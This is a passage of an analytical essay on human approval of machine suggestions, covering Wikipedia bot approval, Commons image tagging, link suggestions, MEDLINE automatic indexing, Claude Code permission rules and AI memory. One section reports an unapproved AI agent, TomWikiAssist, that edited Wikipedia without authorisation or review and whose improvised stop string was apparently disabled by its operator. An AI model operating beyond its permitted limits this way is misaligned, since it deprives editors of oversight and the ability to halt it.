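That seems like good advice, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds, because people can discuss harm without using the word. For example, a member of the group rejected PkbwcgsBot 21, which would have repaired square brackets, because there were too many "CONTEXT issues" to fix them blindly with AutoWikiBrowser. The member was worried that the bot would damage pages, but a count of common phrases could easily miss that.

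The same decision is some evidence against rubber-stamping. The group approved another bot from the same operator, PkbwcgsBot 13, which also used AutoWikiBrowser to fix formatting errors but had a task better suited to the tool. If members had been approving whatever a familiar operator submitted, they would have approved both. However, two requests are too few to show how often the group catches a bad one.

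Approval was not significantly related to how many pages a bot would edit or how often it would run. A careful group could approve larger tasks as readily as smaller ones and limit the added risk by ordering a longer trial or a slower editing rate. A sample of 100 could also miss a modest effect.

In Dalgali and Crowston's model, the odds of approval were more than 90% lower for manual bots, in which a person takes part in the editing. The group may see no need for these bots, because editors can often do such work with AutoWikiBrowser from their own accounts. The lower odds therefore don't necessarily mean that the group distrusts human review.

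The Magioladitis case provides more worrying evidence. The editor who filed it alleged that Magioladitis, while a member of the group, had approved bots that made only cosmetic edits, without consensus and in some cases for his friends. The editor also said that every time he had started a discussion about revoking an approval, the community had revoked it. Magioladitis saw this as an attack on his work and on the people he worked with. The revocations suggest that some approvals were poor, but the editor chose which ones to challenge, so they don't show how common poor approvals were. The Signpost (2017) reported that after the first case, the committee encouraged the group to make sure each task had a clear scope and to resist "scope creep".

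The group's members are mostly people who write and run bots. They can judge well whether a program will work, but are perhaps less likely to anticipate why someone else would object to it, as with HagermanBot. If the group relaxes its checks for operators it trusts, it will also catch fewer of their mistakes before approval. None of this shows that the group is a rubber stamp. A better test would be to follow a random sample of approved tasks for a year and count the errors, complaints and revocations.

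### An AI agent without approval

Language models fit badly into this system. An operator can describe exactly how a bot will repair a link, but not what a model will write about a subject it hasn't chosen yet. Even if the model wrote some good articles in a trial, the next one might misread its sources.

In early March 2026, TomWikiAssist, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude, began writing and editing Wikipedia articles, mainly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. According to the agent's blog post *The Interrogation* (2026), its operator set a general direction, but the agent chose the articles, and the operator did not review the edits before they went live. No one had asked for approval to run a bot.

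The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how Wikipedia's volunteers caught an unapproved AI agent. Patrollers, who read every new article, flagged the agent's writing as AI-generated on 6 March. The agent then disclosed that it was an AI, and an administrator blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

Editors also tried to stop the agent directly. One posted a string of characters meant to trigger safety features in Claude, and the agent went quiet. The string had no effect when an editor tried it again about a week later, and another search of the agent's public code found signs that the operator had changed the code in between. An approved bot would normally have had an operator whom editors could reach, and perhaps a stop button, but here editors had to improvise a stop mechanism that the operator could disable. Blocking the account kept the agent out of the articles, and administrators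 later stopped it from posting on its own discussion page too.

Some editors argued that the rule on bot-like editing already covered AI agents. Others pointed out that an agent can avoid attention by editing at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did. But the policy requires approval for slow bots as well as fast ones, so TomWikiAssist was breaking the rules regardless of its speed. Detecting such agents is the harder problem. Patrollers found TomWikiAssist because it wrote whole articles in a recognisable style. An agent that changed one birth year in an existing article would not have gone through the patrollers' check, and its edit would contain almost no prose to recognise.

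### The rule of March 2026

When TomWikiAssist appeared, Wikipedia already had a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. Editors had adopted it the previous November, and Willison (2025) quotes its wording. The guideline did not cover text that people added to existing articles.

On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a broader rule that prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions. *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* (Maiberg) gives the vote as 40 to 2, while *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports only that more than 40 editors took part. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, told Adair that an agent running 24 hours a day could cause far more disruption than a person could, even with a language model.

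One exception lets editors ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing. They can include some of the suggestions after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. Another exception permits machine translation from Wikipedias in other languages.

The copyediting exception limits what can go wrong, because the reviewer wrote the original text and should know what it was meant to convey. An editor who wrote that a novelist "may have been born in 1871" would probably notice if a suggested rewording changed this to "was born in 1871". But the rule relies on the editor to read the suggestions, which, unlike a bot's task, do not go through a trial.

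## What happened when wiki contributors approved machine suggestions one by one?

Wikimedia, the group of projects that includes Wikipedia, has built tools that suggest small changes and publish each one only if a volunteer accepts it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind these projects, shut down one after volunteers used it to make about 1.5 million edits. It has kept expanding another, which suggests links for new editors to add.

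### Image tags on Wikimedia Commons

Wikimedia Commons is a collection of more than 118 million freely usable images and other media files. Volunteers sort the files into categories, mostly named in English. To let people search in any language, the Wikimedia Foundation introduced *depicts statements*, tags that say what a file shows and link to an entry in Wikidata, a shared database. It then built Computer-Aided Tagging to help volunteers add these tags.

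Wikimedia Commons' *Computer-aided tagging designs* says the tool sent each image to Google's image-recognition service, which returned at most ten suggested tags. A volunteer could accept or ignore each suggestion, and the site published only the accepted ones. The Foundation wanted casual users to be able to tag images "with as little effort as possible", according to *Computer-aided tagging* on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public website where Wikimedia's developers plan their work. The same plan said not to force people to choose yes or no. A volunteer who ignored a suggestion might therefore have rejected it or never considered it.

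In some ways these were good conditions for review. The main evidence was the picture on the screen, so reviewers didn't have to open a linked source. Many of them also knew the picture already. Wikimedia Commons' *Computer-aided tagging* reports that 5,809 people had used the tool by February 2022, and that for 72% of the files, the uploader also added the tags.

Even so, experienced editors were complaining by February 2020 that most of the tags were "way too vague, irrelevant or even detrimental". In 2023 the Foundation proposed asking volunteers to rate a sample of tags. One editor replied that this would make pointless work for an already stretched community, since people had been reporting the problem with examples for three years. A Foundation developer, working alone, then rated 1,000 tags chosen at random from those that people had approved that year. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate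 'depicts' annotations added via CAT* reports that the developer considered 86 of them good, 180 acceptable and 734 bad. The Foundation switched the tool off on 20 September 2023.

### Careless approval and the missing rule

Nearly three quarters of the tags people approved turned out to be bad. The developer recorded why each one was bad, and most of the reasons have little to do with attention, so rubber-stamping may not explain most of the errors.

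| Developer's judgement | Tags | What a reviewer needed to avoid the error |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the image | 112 | To look at the image |
| Right word, wrong meaning | 18 | To check which meaning the tag linked to |
| Tag on a scanned text document | 218 | A rule that such scans get no depicts tags |
| Too general, abstract, incidental or redundant | 376 | A rule on what deserves a tag, and how specific to be |
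| Bad, with no reason listed | 10 | Unclear |
| Acceptable | 180 | |
| Good | 86 | |

Only the first two rows, 13% of the sample, cover mistakes that a reviewer could recognise without knowing a policy. Some of those were still easy to miss. For example, one tag on a picture of a hill said "slope" but linked to the mathematical concept. Some of the tags on scanned documents may also have been plainly false, since the developer seems to have given only one reason per tag.

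Whether the other tags counted as bad depended on what a depicts statement was for, which volunteers had never agreed on. Yu and McDonald (2026), in *Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons*, analysed 595 comments about the tool by 160 users and interviewed 16 of them in late 2024. One interviewee had photographed a Putnam's jumping spider and said the picture could be tagged as that species, a spider, an animal, or eyes, legs and a leaf. Another kept finding that people had tagged a photograph of a tree as depicting Seattle. Some editors removed tags they disagreed with, which led to disputes.

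The developer's ratings caused a similar argument. One commenter accepted incidental objects, general terms and abstract ideas because they helped people search, and counted 425 of the 1,000 tags as good. Another replied that a depicts statement should record what an image shows, and that search keywords needed a separate field. The same approvals were therefore 8.6% good by one standard and 42.5% by another. Even a volunteer who examined every picture closely could still have failed one of these standards. Without an agreed rule, neither the error rate nor the catch rate has a definite value.

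Even under the lenient standard, 433 tags would still be bad, about half of them on scanned documents. The Foundation had planned to exclude scans of book pages, but many text documents evidently got through. The developer estimated that better filters could remove 296 of the bad tags by blocking document scans, abstract terms and mathematical concepts. Even then, 62% of the remaining tags would have been bad by the developer's standard.

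Some volunteers were probably careless. Over a tenth of the sampled tags named something not in the picture, and one interviewee said that certain users just wanted to add as many tags as possible, which the tool's game-like design encouraged. But another interviewee described a user who had tagged a photograph of the countryside as depicting "green". That user may well have looked at the picture, since it was mostly green. The interviewee blamed the tool's builders, because users assumed that suggested tags were wanted.

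Some vague tags were deliberate. One contributor, when unsure what a garment was called, would tag it as cloth and hope that someone who knew more about Indian fashion would correct it later. This is a sensible way to share work on a wiki, but the tool didn't let contributors mark a tag as provisional or discuss it with others, so a deliberate first guess looked the same as a careless click.

Yu and McDonald's evidence about motives is limited because most of their interviewees were experienced editors, and some of them were describing what newcomers had been thinking. The developer's sample can't settle the question either, because it included only approved tags. It shows how many approvals were bad, but not how many bad suggestions volunteers rejected. If 95% of Google's suggestions were bad by the developer's standard, volunteers who rejected 87% of the bad ones and accepted 90% of the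 rest would still have produced a set of tags that was 73% bad. If only 75% of the suggestions were bad, the same result would mean that the volunteers had hardly distinguished good suggestions from bad ones.

The suggestions were poor partly because Google's model was not built for Commons and analysed only the image, not the descriptions and categories that volunteers had already written, which often said exactly what the picture showed. Several interviewees wanted narrower tasks. One suggested having a model sort the 30,000 or more photographs of fireworks by colour. Volunteers could agree on what counts as a right answer on that task, and would know why they were doing it. Estermann (2023), in *Image to Concept*, a report on a related tagging tool, likewise recommended discussing what good tagging is.

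A later trial suggests that a clearer task can help. *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* (Bayer, 2026) summarises a pilot in which Wikipedia's Android app offered machine-written short descriptions of articles to people who were already editing those descriptions. It covered 12 languages, 375 editors and more than 3,900 articles. Raters gave 90% of the accepted descriptions at least 3 out of 5, and the average was close to that for descriptions written by people. The clearer task may not be the only reason, since the model may also have been better at writing descriptions than Google's was at tagging.

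### Removing the tags

After the usual discussion and approval, Commons volunteers used a bot to undo the tagging. Wikimedia Commons' *Mass revert computer-aided tagging* reports that the bot checked 1,488,983 edits and reverted 1,291,250 (86.7%) of them. The bot skipped tags added by administrators, some other trusted users, and anyone who had opted out.

By the time the bot checked the edits, other people had removed the tags from only 5.8% of them. If the tags were as bad overall as in the 2023 sample, about 1.09 million had been bad, and other people had removed at most 8% of those. The Foundation had planned to check that the tool's edits were not reverted more often than the average edit. Anyone who relied on that check could have concluded that the tool was working well. Few people look at the tags on a given photograph, and those who do may not bother to remove one that is merely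 useless.

The bot also removed good tags, about 110,000 of them if the sample was typical, along with about 230,000 acceptable ones. Volunteers could restore individual tags, but checking more than a million by hand would have taken a huge amount of work. Once a record contains that many approvals of unknown quality, discarding them all may take less effort than finding the ones worth keeping.

### Suggested links for new editors

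"Add a link" is one of Wikipedia's *structured tasks*, which break editing into small steps for newcomers. A model finds words in an article that could link to other articles, and the newcomer accepts or declines each suggestion. The task is meant both to improve articles and to get people to make a first edit.

The Wikimedia Foundation tested the tool with 130,179 new accounts on ten Wikipedias between May and October 2021. It randomly gave 40% of them machine-suggested links. Another 40% got a version without machine learning, which took them to an article that needed links but had them find the links themselves. The remaining 20% had no suggested tasks. The Foundation's *2021 Add a Link Experiment Analysis* (2021) reports results for edits to articles and their discussion pages.

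| Outcome | No tasks | Find links yourself | Suggested links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a first edit within a day | 27.2% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Made a first edit that nobody reverted within 48 hours | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.2% |
| Also came back within two weeks and made another such edit | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Edits reverted within 48 hours, among people who edited | 26.7% | No significant difference from no tasks | 23.8% |

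The random assignment makes this good evidence that the tool gets more people to edit, but the evidence that it keeps them editing is weaker. People given suggested links returned more often than those given no tasks, but not significantly more often than those who had to find links themselves. The difference from the no-task group also disappeared once the analysts accounted for how much people had edited on their first day, so the tool probably worked mainly by getting more people started.

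The lower revert rate is weak evidence about whether newcomers review suggestions carefully. It covers all of their article edits, including ones unrelated to the tool. Adding a link is also a safer edit than rewriting a paragraph, so reverts could fall even if newcomers accepted every suggested link. The comparison leaves out people who never edited, so the groups may contain different kinds of people.

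In a later test on English Wikipedia, the share of newcomers on the mobile website who made an unreverted first edit rose by 33.7% and the revert rate fell by 19.6%, both in relative terms, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. In September 2025 the Foundation extended the tool from 20% of English Wikipedia's newcomers to all of them. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Product Analytics* found that the share of newer registered editors' edits that survived 48 hours rose from 82.9% in the month before to 83.7% in the month after. The analyst cautioned that other changes over those months might explain the difference.

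### The patrollers' side

Patrollers, who check newcomers' edits, were less happy. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Structured Tasks* summarises complaints about the link and image tasks on the Arabic, Spanish and Russian Wikipedias. Patrollers said the number of edits was a burden and many were poor or added little. They also wanted more say in how the Foundation measured quality.

The links that newcomers approved became a second review queue for patrollers. A newcomer can accept a link in a moment, but a patroller checking it has to read the sentence and see whether the link leads to the right article. In the plan for its English Wikipedia test, posted on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation acknowledges that these tasks create extra work for patrollers, but says that most Wikipedias have decided the benefits are worth it.

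The complaint about value resembles the argument over image tags. A link from the word "France" to the article on France is correct, but experienced editors may think that readers don't need it. A newcomer who doesn't know this has no reason to decline the suggestion. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Share experiment results for enwiki "Add a Link" experiment* lists two changes the Foundation made after hearing from English Wikipedia's editors. One stopped the tool from suggesting links to countries, and the other let communities restrict the task to new editors. The first probably helps more than asking newcomers to pay attention would, because the software can now apply a preference that was previously unwritten.

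### Why reverts undercount errors

The Foundation's own analysis gives three reasons why the revert rate may not reflect the quality of the suggested links. One edit often adds several links, and if most of them are good, a patroller may leave the edit alone. Or the patroller may remove the bad links by hand, which the analysis doesn't count as a revert. And on wikis where the tool produces many edits, some patrollers have found that these edits are usually fine and check them less closely than others.

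The first reason alone can hide most errors. Suppose a tenth of accepted links are wrong, that errors are independent, and that each edit adds five links. The chance that an edit contains at least one wrong link is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

But fewer than 1% of edits have three or more wrong links. If patrollers revert an edit only when most of its links are wrong, they will revert fewer than 1% of edits, even though two in five contain an error.

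The third reason is complacency among the patrollers who are supposed to catch newcomers' mistakes. If the model got worse, newcomers might accept more bad links while patrollers still didn't check them, and the revert rate would hardly change. The 48-hour limit adds to the problem, since a wrong link in a rarely read article can easily go unnoticed for two days.

If reverts suddenly double, something has probably gone wrong, but a steady rate doesn't show that the links are good. When the Foundation checked the tool on the Japanese, Chinese and Urdu Wikipedias in December 2025, it considered the revert rate healthy if it stayed within about 10% of earlier results, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Growth Team*. That would detect a sharp change in how often people reverted links, but the earlier rates could have been too low for the same reasons.

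### The same wrong link three times

An editor on English Wikipedia had to remove the same wrong link from the article on Cecil Duncan three times. The link went to the Eastern Canada Amateur Hockey Association, which existed from 1906 to 1909, but the article meant a similarly named association from the 1940s. *When a Link Suggestion is reverted*, a 2026 report on Wikimedia Phabricator, explains why. The software stops offering a suggestion if a newcomer declines it, but if a newcomer accepts it and another editor later reverts the edit, the software still counts the suggestion as a success and can offer it to the next newcomer.

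As in the library's queue, the same proposal could come back after being rejected. This software did record rejections, but only those made by newcomers, the least experienced people involved. An editor who knew Canadian hockey history could remove the link, but the software could suggest it again until a newcomer declined it. If each newcomer had a one in four chance of declining the link, and an editor reverted it every time someone accepted it, the editor would have to revert it three times on average before a newcomer declined it.

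The report proposes that the software withdraw a suggestion after a revert, and perhaps use reverted links to train the model. Withdrawing the suggestion seems clearly worthwhile, although a revert can remove good links along with a bad one. Training on reverted links could spread such mistakes to similar suggestions, so it would need more care. The Foundation had not settled on a solution, and the task was still open.

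Like the mix-up between the two novelists, the hockey link error could get past an attentive newcomer. The names were similar and the subject was the same, so the newcomer would have had to compare dates in two articles to notice it.

### Limits on hasty approval

A wrong image is more noticeable than a wrong link, so the Foundation considered stronger safeguards for "Add an image", which suggests images for articles that lack them. A recent campaign to add photographs to Wikipedia articles had shown the risk. Most participants did useful work, but some made many weak edits, and English Wikipedia limited participants to 25 campaign edits a day.

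MMiller_WMF (2021), in *Add an image*, proposed four ways to identify newcomers who might be doing damage. The software could limit how many suggestions each person handled per day. It could also restrict people whose edits were often reverted, who spent too little time on each decision, or who accepted or rejected suggestions more often than the algorithm's accuracy would suggest. The first version would use only the daily limit. After accepting or rejecting 25 suggestions, a newcomer would have to wait until midnight for more, though skipped suggestions would not count.

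A daily limit reduces the damage one careless person can do, but it doesn't make anyone more careful. It also stops a careful person who would have handled the 26th suggestion well. A limit based on reverts targets people whose work has caused problems, but only if other editors notice them.

The ratio of yes to no is the most interesting of the four because it uses an individual's approval rate. How well it works depends on the quality of the suggestions. If 70% are right, a newcomer who judges perfectly has only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of seeing 25 right ones in a row, so 25 straight approvals would be strong evidence of carelessness. If 97% are right, that chance is 47%, and the same record would be very weak evidence. The test therefore becomes less informative as the model improves. It would also miss someone who clicked yes and no at random in the expected proportions.

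The Foundation eventually declined the proposal. Few newcomers were handling many image suggestions. Even the busiest averaged fewer than ten a day, while some people using "Add a link" had made about 100. Other editors rarely reverted the image edits. The limits would also have been complicated to build, and a product manager suspected they would mainly reassure patrollers, which the manager called "security theater".

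The low number of heavy users is a good reason not to build a limit of 25 a day. The low number of reverts is a weaker reason, since it may reflect how closely patrollers were checking. The product manager noted, however, that communities could already lower the daily limit on image tasks for newcomers. No one in the discussion mentioned a working limit based on speed, reverts or the ratio of answers.

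The Foundation returned to the question of speed when it planned to bring image suggestions back to its Android app, after a trial there in 2021. The goal, according to the plan on Wikimedia Phabricator, was for people to spend at least ten seconds evaluating each image before publishing it. The plan also required some way to stop people from repeatedly pressing yes in under five seconds, and set a ceiling of 15% on the revert rate. People would have to answer yes, no or not sure before moving on from an image. Their answers would provide information that the Commons tool had not collected, although someone in a hurry could press "not sure" as easily as "skip".

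These were targets, and the plan doesn't show whether the app met them. They also seem modest. The plan set a target of at least eight edits per session on average, which would take only 80 seconds at ten seconds each. It describes a hypothetical user adding images with one hand while riding a bus in Bogotá and listening to music. This resembles the divided attention that made people miss errors in the experiments on automation bias.

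Ten seconds may be plenty to check a photograph of a well-known building but far too little for a portrait of an obscure politician who shares a name with someone else. The time spent also doesn't show what the person did. In *What constitutes an editing endeavour that needs to be discussed*, a discussion among contributors to the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, one contributor gave the example of a tool that suggested updates to the tags for cycle lanes. In this contributor's view, someone who had never ridden a bicycle and accepted every suggestion was making a bot edit, while a local cyclist who compared each one with aerial photographs was making a human edit. A minimum time per decision would stop the first person only if they also clicked quickly.

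## What changes when the approved item is a curated record, a rule or an AI system's memory?

If an editor approves the wrong birth year for a novelist in a library catalogue, the mistake misleads everyone who looks up the novelist until someone corrects it, whereas the same mistake in a chatbot's answer misleads the person who asked. Other entries may also depend on the mistake. A cataloguer might use the year to decide which of two writers wrote an early pamphlet, or a model might cite the catalogue when it proposes the same year to a second library.

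An editor at the second library would then see an obituary and a catalogue that agree. Because the catalogue copied the obituary, if the obituary has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is also 5%. Two independent sources with that error rate would very rarely give the same wrong year.

### How stored errors build up

Suppose *k* errors enter a database each week, and people find and remove a fraction *r* of the errors present each week. The number of errors grows until removals match arrivals, which happens when

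number of errors = k / r

In the earlier example, the later model and its inattentive editors let 9 errors into the catalogue per 1,000 proposals. If the library processes 1,000 proposals a week and people find 3% of the stored errors each week, the number of errors in the catalogue will level off at 9 / 0.03 = 300. If the catalogue starts with no errors, it will have 150 after about 23 weeks.

The library could halve that number by doubling the share of errors that people find each week, or by halving the number that enter. To halve the number that enter, editors would have to raise their catch rate from 10% to 55%. A better model would also help, but slowly. If only one error a week entered from now on, the catalogue would eventually settle at about 33 errors, but after 23 weeks it would still have about 167.

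The number of corrections is a poor guide to how many errors remain. Once the number of errors has settled, people remove 9 a week whatever the value of *r*. If they found only 0.3% of errors each week, they would still end up making 9 corrections a week, but the catalogue would contain 3,000 errors.

If each stored error leads to an average of *b* new ones a week, the total settles higher, at k / (r − b). With *b* at 1%, that is 450 errors instead of 300. If *b* reaches 3%, the total keeps growing. Real databases don't follow this formula exactly, because people find obvious errors quickly and may never find subtle ones.

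In a very large database, *r* is probably small. Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, note that human checking is so costly that it can cover only a small fraction of the statements that need it. Wikidata alone has about 1.5 billion statements. Adam and Kliegr had a language model compare 1,719 true statements and as many false ones with passages from research abstracts. The model confirmed 44% of the true statements, and 88% of all the statements it confirmed were true, which implies it confirmed about 6% of the false ones.

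If 1% of a database's statements were false, this checker would leave 56% of all statements unconfirmed, and a person reviewing those would still read about 59 true statements for every false one. Newer models would probably do better than the one used in 2024.

### From suggested subject terms to automatic ones

The US National Library of Medicine first had people choose from a machine's suggestions, then switched to having them check only part of the machine's output. The library's MEDLINE database describes articles from more than 5,000 biomedical journals. Each record has terms from a list of about 30,000 medical subject headings, so someone who searches for "Myocardial Infarction" also finds articles that only say "heart attack". Specialists called indexers used to read the full text of each article and choose the terms.

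In 2002 the library gave its indexers the Medical Text Indexer, a program that suggested terms based on an article's title and abstract. *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) reports that indexers consulted it for 16% of articles that year and 62% in 2014. The library paid its contract indexers by the article, so the increase is better evidence that the suggestions saved time than that they improved the records.

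*The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature* (Krithara, Mork and colleagues, 2023) describes how the library then reduced human review in stages. In 2011 the program began to index 14 journals on which it did well, and experienced indexers revised its work as they would a novice's. From 2017 the library tested full automation on some journals, with indexers reviewing every article but reading only the title and abstract. In late 2019 the library began a pilot with eight journals in which indexers reviewed only a small sample of articles. This approach covered 40% of journals in 2021 and all of them from April 2022.

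The library had good reasons to automate. In January 2021, 576,735 articles were waiting for indexing, and human indexing took an average of 145 days. Automation cleared the backlog and cut the wait to less than a day. Articles in the backlog had no subject terms, so an imperfect record immediately could be more useful than a better one five months later.

The library promised that human indexers would still have a significant role in quality assurance (announcement quoted in Price, 2021, *National Library of Medicine (NLM) is Transitioning to Automated MeSH Indexing*). By 2023, curators were checking 100 random articles a day, plus certain types of article that the program handled less well, such as those about genes and proteins. On one day in February 2023, the program indexed 3,420 articles in English alone, so the random sample was less than 3% of the total.

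A sample that small can measure quality but will miss most individual errors. However, the curators use what they find to improve the program and correct other affected articles, so checking one article can sometimes fix many. In April 2024 the library replaced the program with a neural network called MTIX. NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) says people would review roughly a third of the articles it indexed, focusing on those that matter most to users.

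### Did the suggestions sway the indexers?

The library's early studies had no comparison group that indexed the same articles without suggestions, so they give only hints. In *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MetaMap* (1997), Aronson, Marcetich and Port put suggested terms directly into the records of 54 articles, and six experienced indexers had to delete the wrong ones. The match between the suggestions and the final terms scored 74% on a measure that was normally 60% or less. Perhaps the indexers left in some terms they would not have chosen. But the sample was small, and the researchers had removed the weakest suggestions beforehand.

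The indexers disliked the task, which felt like correcting a poor novice's work. For example, the program could suggest "Menopause" for any article that used a form of the verb "to change".

For its next test, the library showed the suggestions in a separate list. The National Library of Medicine's *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MTI* (2002) reports that ten indexers used 29% of the suggested terms. One wrote, "I found myself considering terms that I ordinarily wouldn't have indexed." After each article, the indexers answered a questionnaire about the suggestions they had not used, and four then went back and added at least one. They may have given in to the suggestions or been reminded of something they had missed. Suggestions can therefore correct a person's omissions as well as introduce the machine's errors.

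Ruiz and Aronson, in *User-centered Evaluation of the Medical Text Indexing (MTI) System*, surveyed 48 indexers in 2007. Of the 28 who regularly used the system's suggestions, 12 agreed that these encouraged them to add extraneous terms, and 8 disagreed. Only 6 had confidence in the suggestions' accuracy, but 17 said they helped produce a high-quality result. Less experienced indexers used them more, and several indexers relied on them for unfamiliar subjects, where they were probably least able to recognise a bad suggestion. Some supervisors compared their indexers' work with the suggestions to see who was relying on them too heavily.

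Poor suggestions may have kept indexers attentive. Krithara and colleagues say that until about 2010, only 30% of the suggestions were right, and indexers kept returning to the article to see whether a strange term was a mistake or something they had overlooked. After the library made the program more selective, about 50% of its suggestions were right. This saved time but gave indexers less reason to reread the article.

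The program's later F1 scores are also suggestive. F1 combines the share of the program's terms that are right with the share of the right terms it finds. When indexers reviewed every article in the trial that began in 2017, the program scored about 0.88 against their final terms. But it scored only 0.58 against human indexing on a random sample of about 40,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin.

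Some of this gap must come from the choice of journals, and some from the reviewers reading only titles and abstracts, so they could not add topics that appeared only in the full text. But the reviewers also started from the program's terms and may have changed only what looked clearly wrong. The scores don't show how much each of these mattered.

Once indexers reviewed only a small sample, the score rose to 0.99. Krithara and colleagues call this a "false boost", because nobody corrected the articles outside the sample. If people reviewed a tenth of the articles and the rest counted as perfect, a true score of 0.88 would appear as 0.99.

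In *Leave the Judgment to Me*, a librarian describes cataloguing a book about the Salween Peace Park in Myanmar and only then asking an AI tool for subject terms. The tool's first choice was a subject the librarian had already considered and rejected. The librarian suspected that starting with the tool's list would have led to less exploration and a more superficial record. This is one person's guess, but it fits the experiments on anchoring.

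### How good are the automatic terms?

Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, checked 711 records that the older program had indexed in early 2023 without human revision. The terms represented the article's main concepts in 53% of the records and were deficient in the other 47%. The most common problem, in 43% of all records, was that an important concept was missing. The program also added some odd terms, such as the term for copper on an article about chronic urticaria, an itchy skin condition abbreviated in the article as "CU".

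Medical librarians, not trained indexers, checked the records, and they did not assess any records indexed by people. The study therefore doesn't show that people would have done better.

Human indexers often disagree with each other too. Mork and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which pairs of indexers agreed on about 55% of the terms that either used. MTIX's overall F1 score of 0.74 equals about 59% on that measure, so MTIX agrees with human indexers about as well as they agreed with each other. But many of the indexers in the newer comparison had probably seen the older program's suggestions, which could have made their choices more predictable. Two people can also disagree about minor topics while both include the main one. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 publications and concluded that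 MTIX was not yet fully equivalent to human indexing.

Missing terms are also harder to find afterwards than wrong ones. Someone who searches for copper and gets an article about a skin condition can report the mistake, but they won't know to report a relevant article that never appears because it lacks the right term. In the error-stock model, *r* is probably much lower for omissions, which were the main problem in this sample.

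### Old errors and new software

Wilson (2025), in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, examined all 1,705 records that the library's software had labelled as about apple trees. At least 135 of the labels were wrong, mostly because the article used a phrase such as "bad apples" or mentioned something such as the company Apple. MTIX had labelled 82 of the records, all correctly. If it had still been wrong 5% of the time, the chance of finding no errors in 82 records would have been only about 1.5%, so it had probably improved on this kind of error.

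But the new software did not fix the old records. In May 2025, more than a year after the switch, a cancer editorial called "Tackling Metastasis" still had the term "Football" and no term for cancer. Better software reduces new errors, but somebody still has to find the old ones or run the software on the old records.

Errors can also spread to publications about the database. In their review, Giustini and colleagues attribute the 135 apple errors to MTIX, although Wilson found that it had made none of them.

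The older program could spread errors within MEDLINE because it chose terms partly based on similar records. It labelled an article about undernutrition among older adults in Ethiopia with "Infant, Newborn". Amar-Zifkin and colleagues think this was because far more of the existing records on undernutrition in Ethiopia concerned infants. Those records may all have been labelled correctly, but a wrong term could spread in the same way.

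MTIX was trained on records published between 2007 and 2022. Indexers were using the older program's suggestions during those years, and towards the end that program indexed many articles without individual review. Unless the library left those articles out, MTIX may have learned some of the older program's mistakes. The library has curators index some articles by hand to teach the software new terms and changes in meaning, which should help with those terms.

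### Standing permission rules

A person who approves a rule also approves actions that nobody has proposed yet. In Claude Code, for example, a user who is tired of permission prompts can create a rule that lets a whole class of commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created such a rule for shell commands, which can delete files or send data to other computers.

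Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can run shell commands. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had created a rule. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one. Otherwise, just under half did.

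A rule that allows Python scripts also covers a script that deletes the project, but a user who has approved several harmless scripts may think of the rule as permission for more scripts like those.

If the rule replaces 50 prompts a day, it authorises 12,500 actions over 250 working days. Answering each prompt in two seconds would take about seven hours in total, so half an hour finding a narrower rule would be worthwhile. But people often make these rules in the middle of a task, when they want the interruptions to stop.

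Creating a rule can still be sensible, since most prompts are for safe commands. A broad rule may also remove less protection than it seems to, because Anthropic's paid testers caught only about one in seven dangerous commands when prompted. But the rule removes the chance of catching any of them, and the approval rate doesn't reflect the rule's effects because it covers only the prompts that still appear. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

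Old rules can also take effect again after people have forgotten them. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest rules but leaves them in the user's settings, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Rules for editing records work much the same way. Suppose the library's editor approves a rule that accepts a new birth year whenever the name in an obituary matches the name in the catalogue. If the rule changes 5,000 entries and 1% of the obituaries are about someone else, that single approval creates 50 errors. A short trial, like those Wikipedia requires for bots, could easily miss errors this rare, so the editor would also need to think about how the rule could fail.

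One advantage of a rule is that its errors share a cause. If the catalogue records which rule made each change, an editor who finds one mistaken identity can check every other change that rule made. If the editor had approved 50 such errors one at a time, someone might have to find each one separately.

### Memories

An AI assistant's *memory* consists of notes it saves in one session and uses in later ones, such as a user's preferences, facts about a project or instructions for a task. An assistant can ask before it saves a memory, or it can save the memory and let the user inspect or delete it later. Only the first is a proposal in the sense used here. The second is more like an edit to a wiki page, except that only one person may be able to notice a mistake in a private memory.

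An AI system's memory can work like a record or a rule. If the library's assistant saves "this novelist was born in 1877" and the year is wrong, it may repeat the mistake whenever the novelist comes up. If it saves "this newspaper's obituaries are reliable for birth years", it may stop looking for a second source. An editor who has just approved ten correct birth years from that newspaper would have good reason to approve the second memory. But later proposals might then come with less evidence, which would make it harder to notice when the assistant has used the wrong writer's obituary.

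Memories can also become wrong after someone has correctly approved them, because people change jobs and projects change their requirements. Suppose an assistant has 200 memories, 0.5% of the accurate ones go out of date each week, and the user finds and updates 3% of the outdated ones each week. The outdated share settles at

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.03) = 1/7

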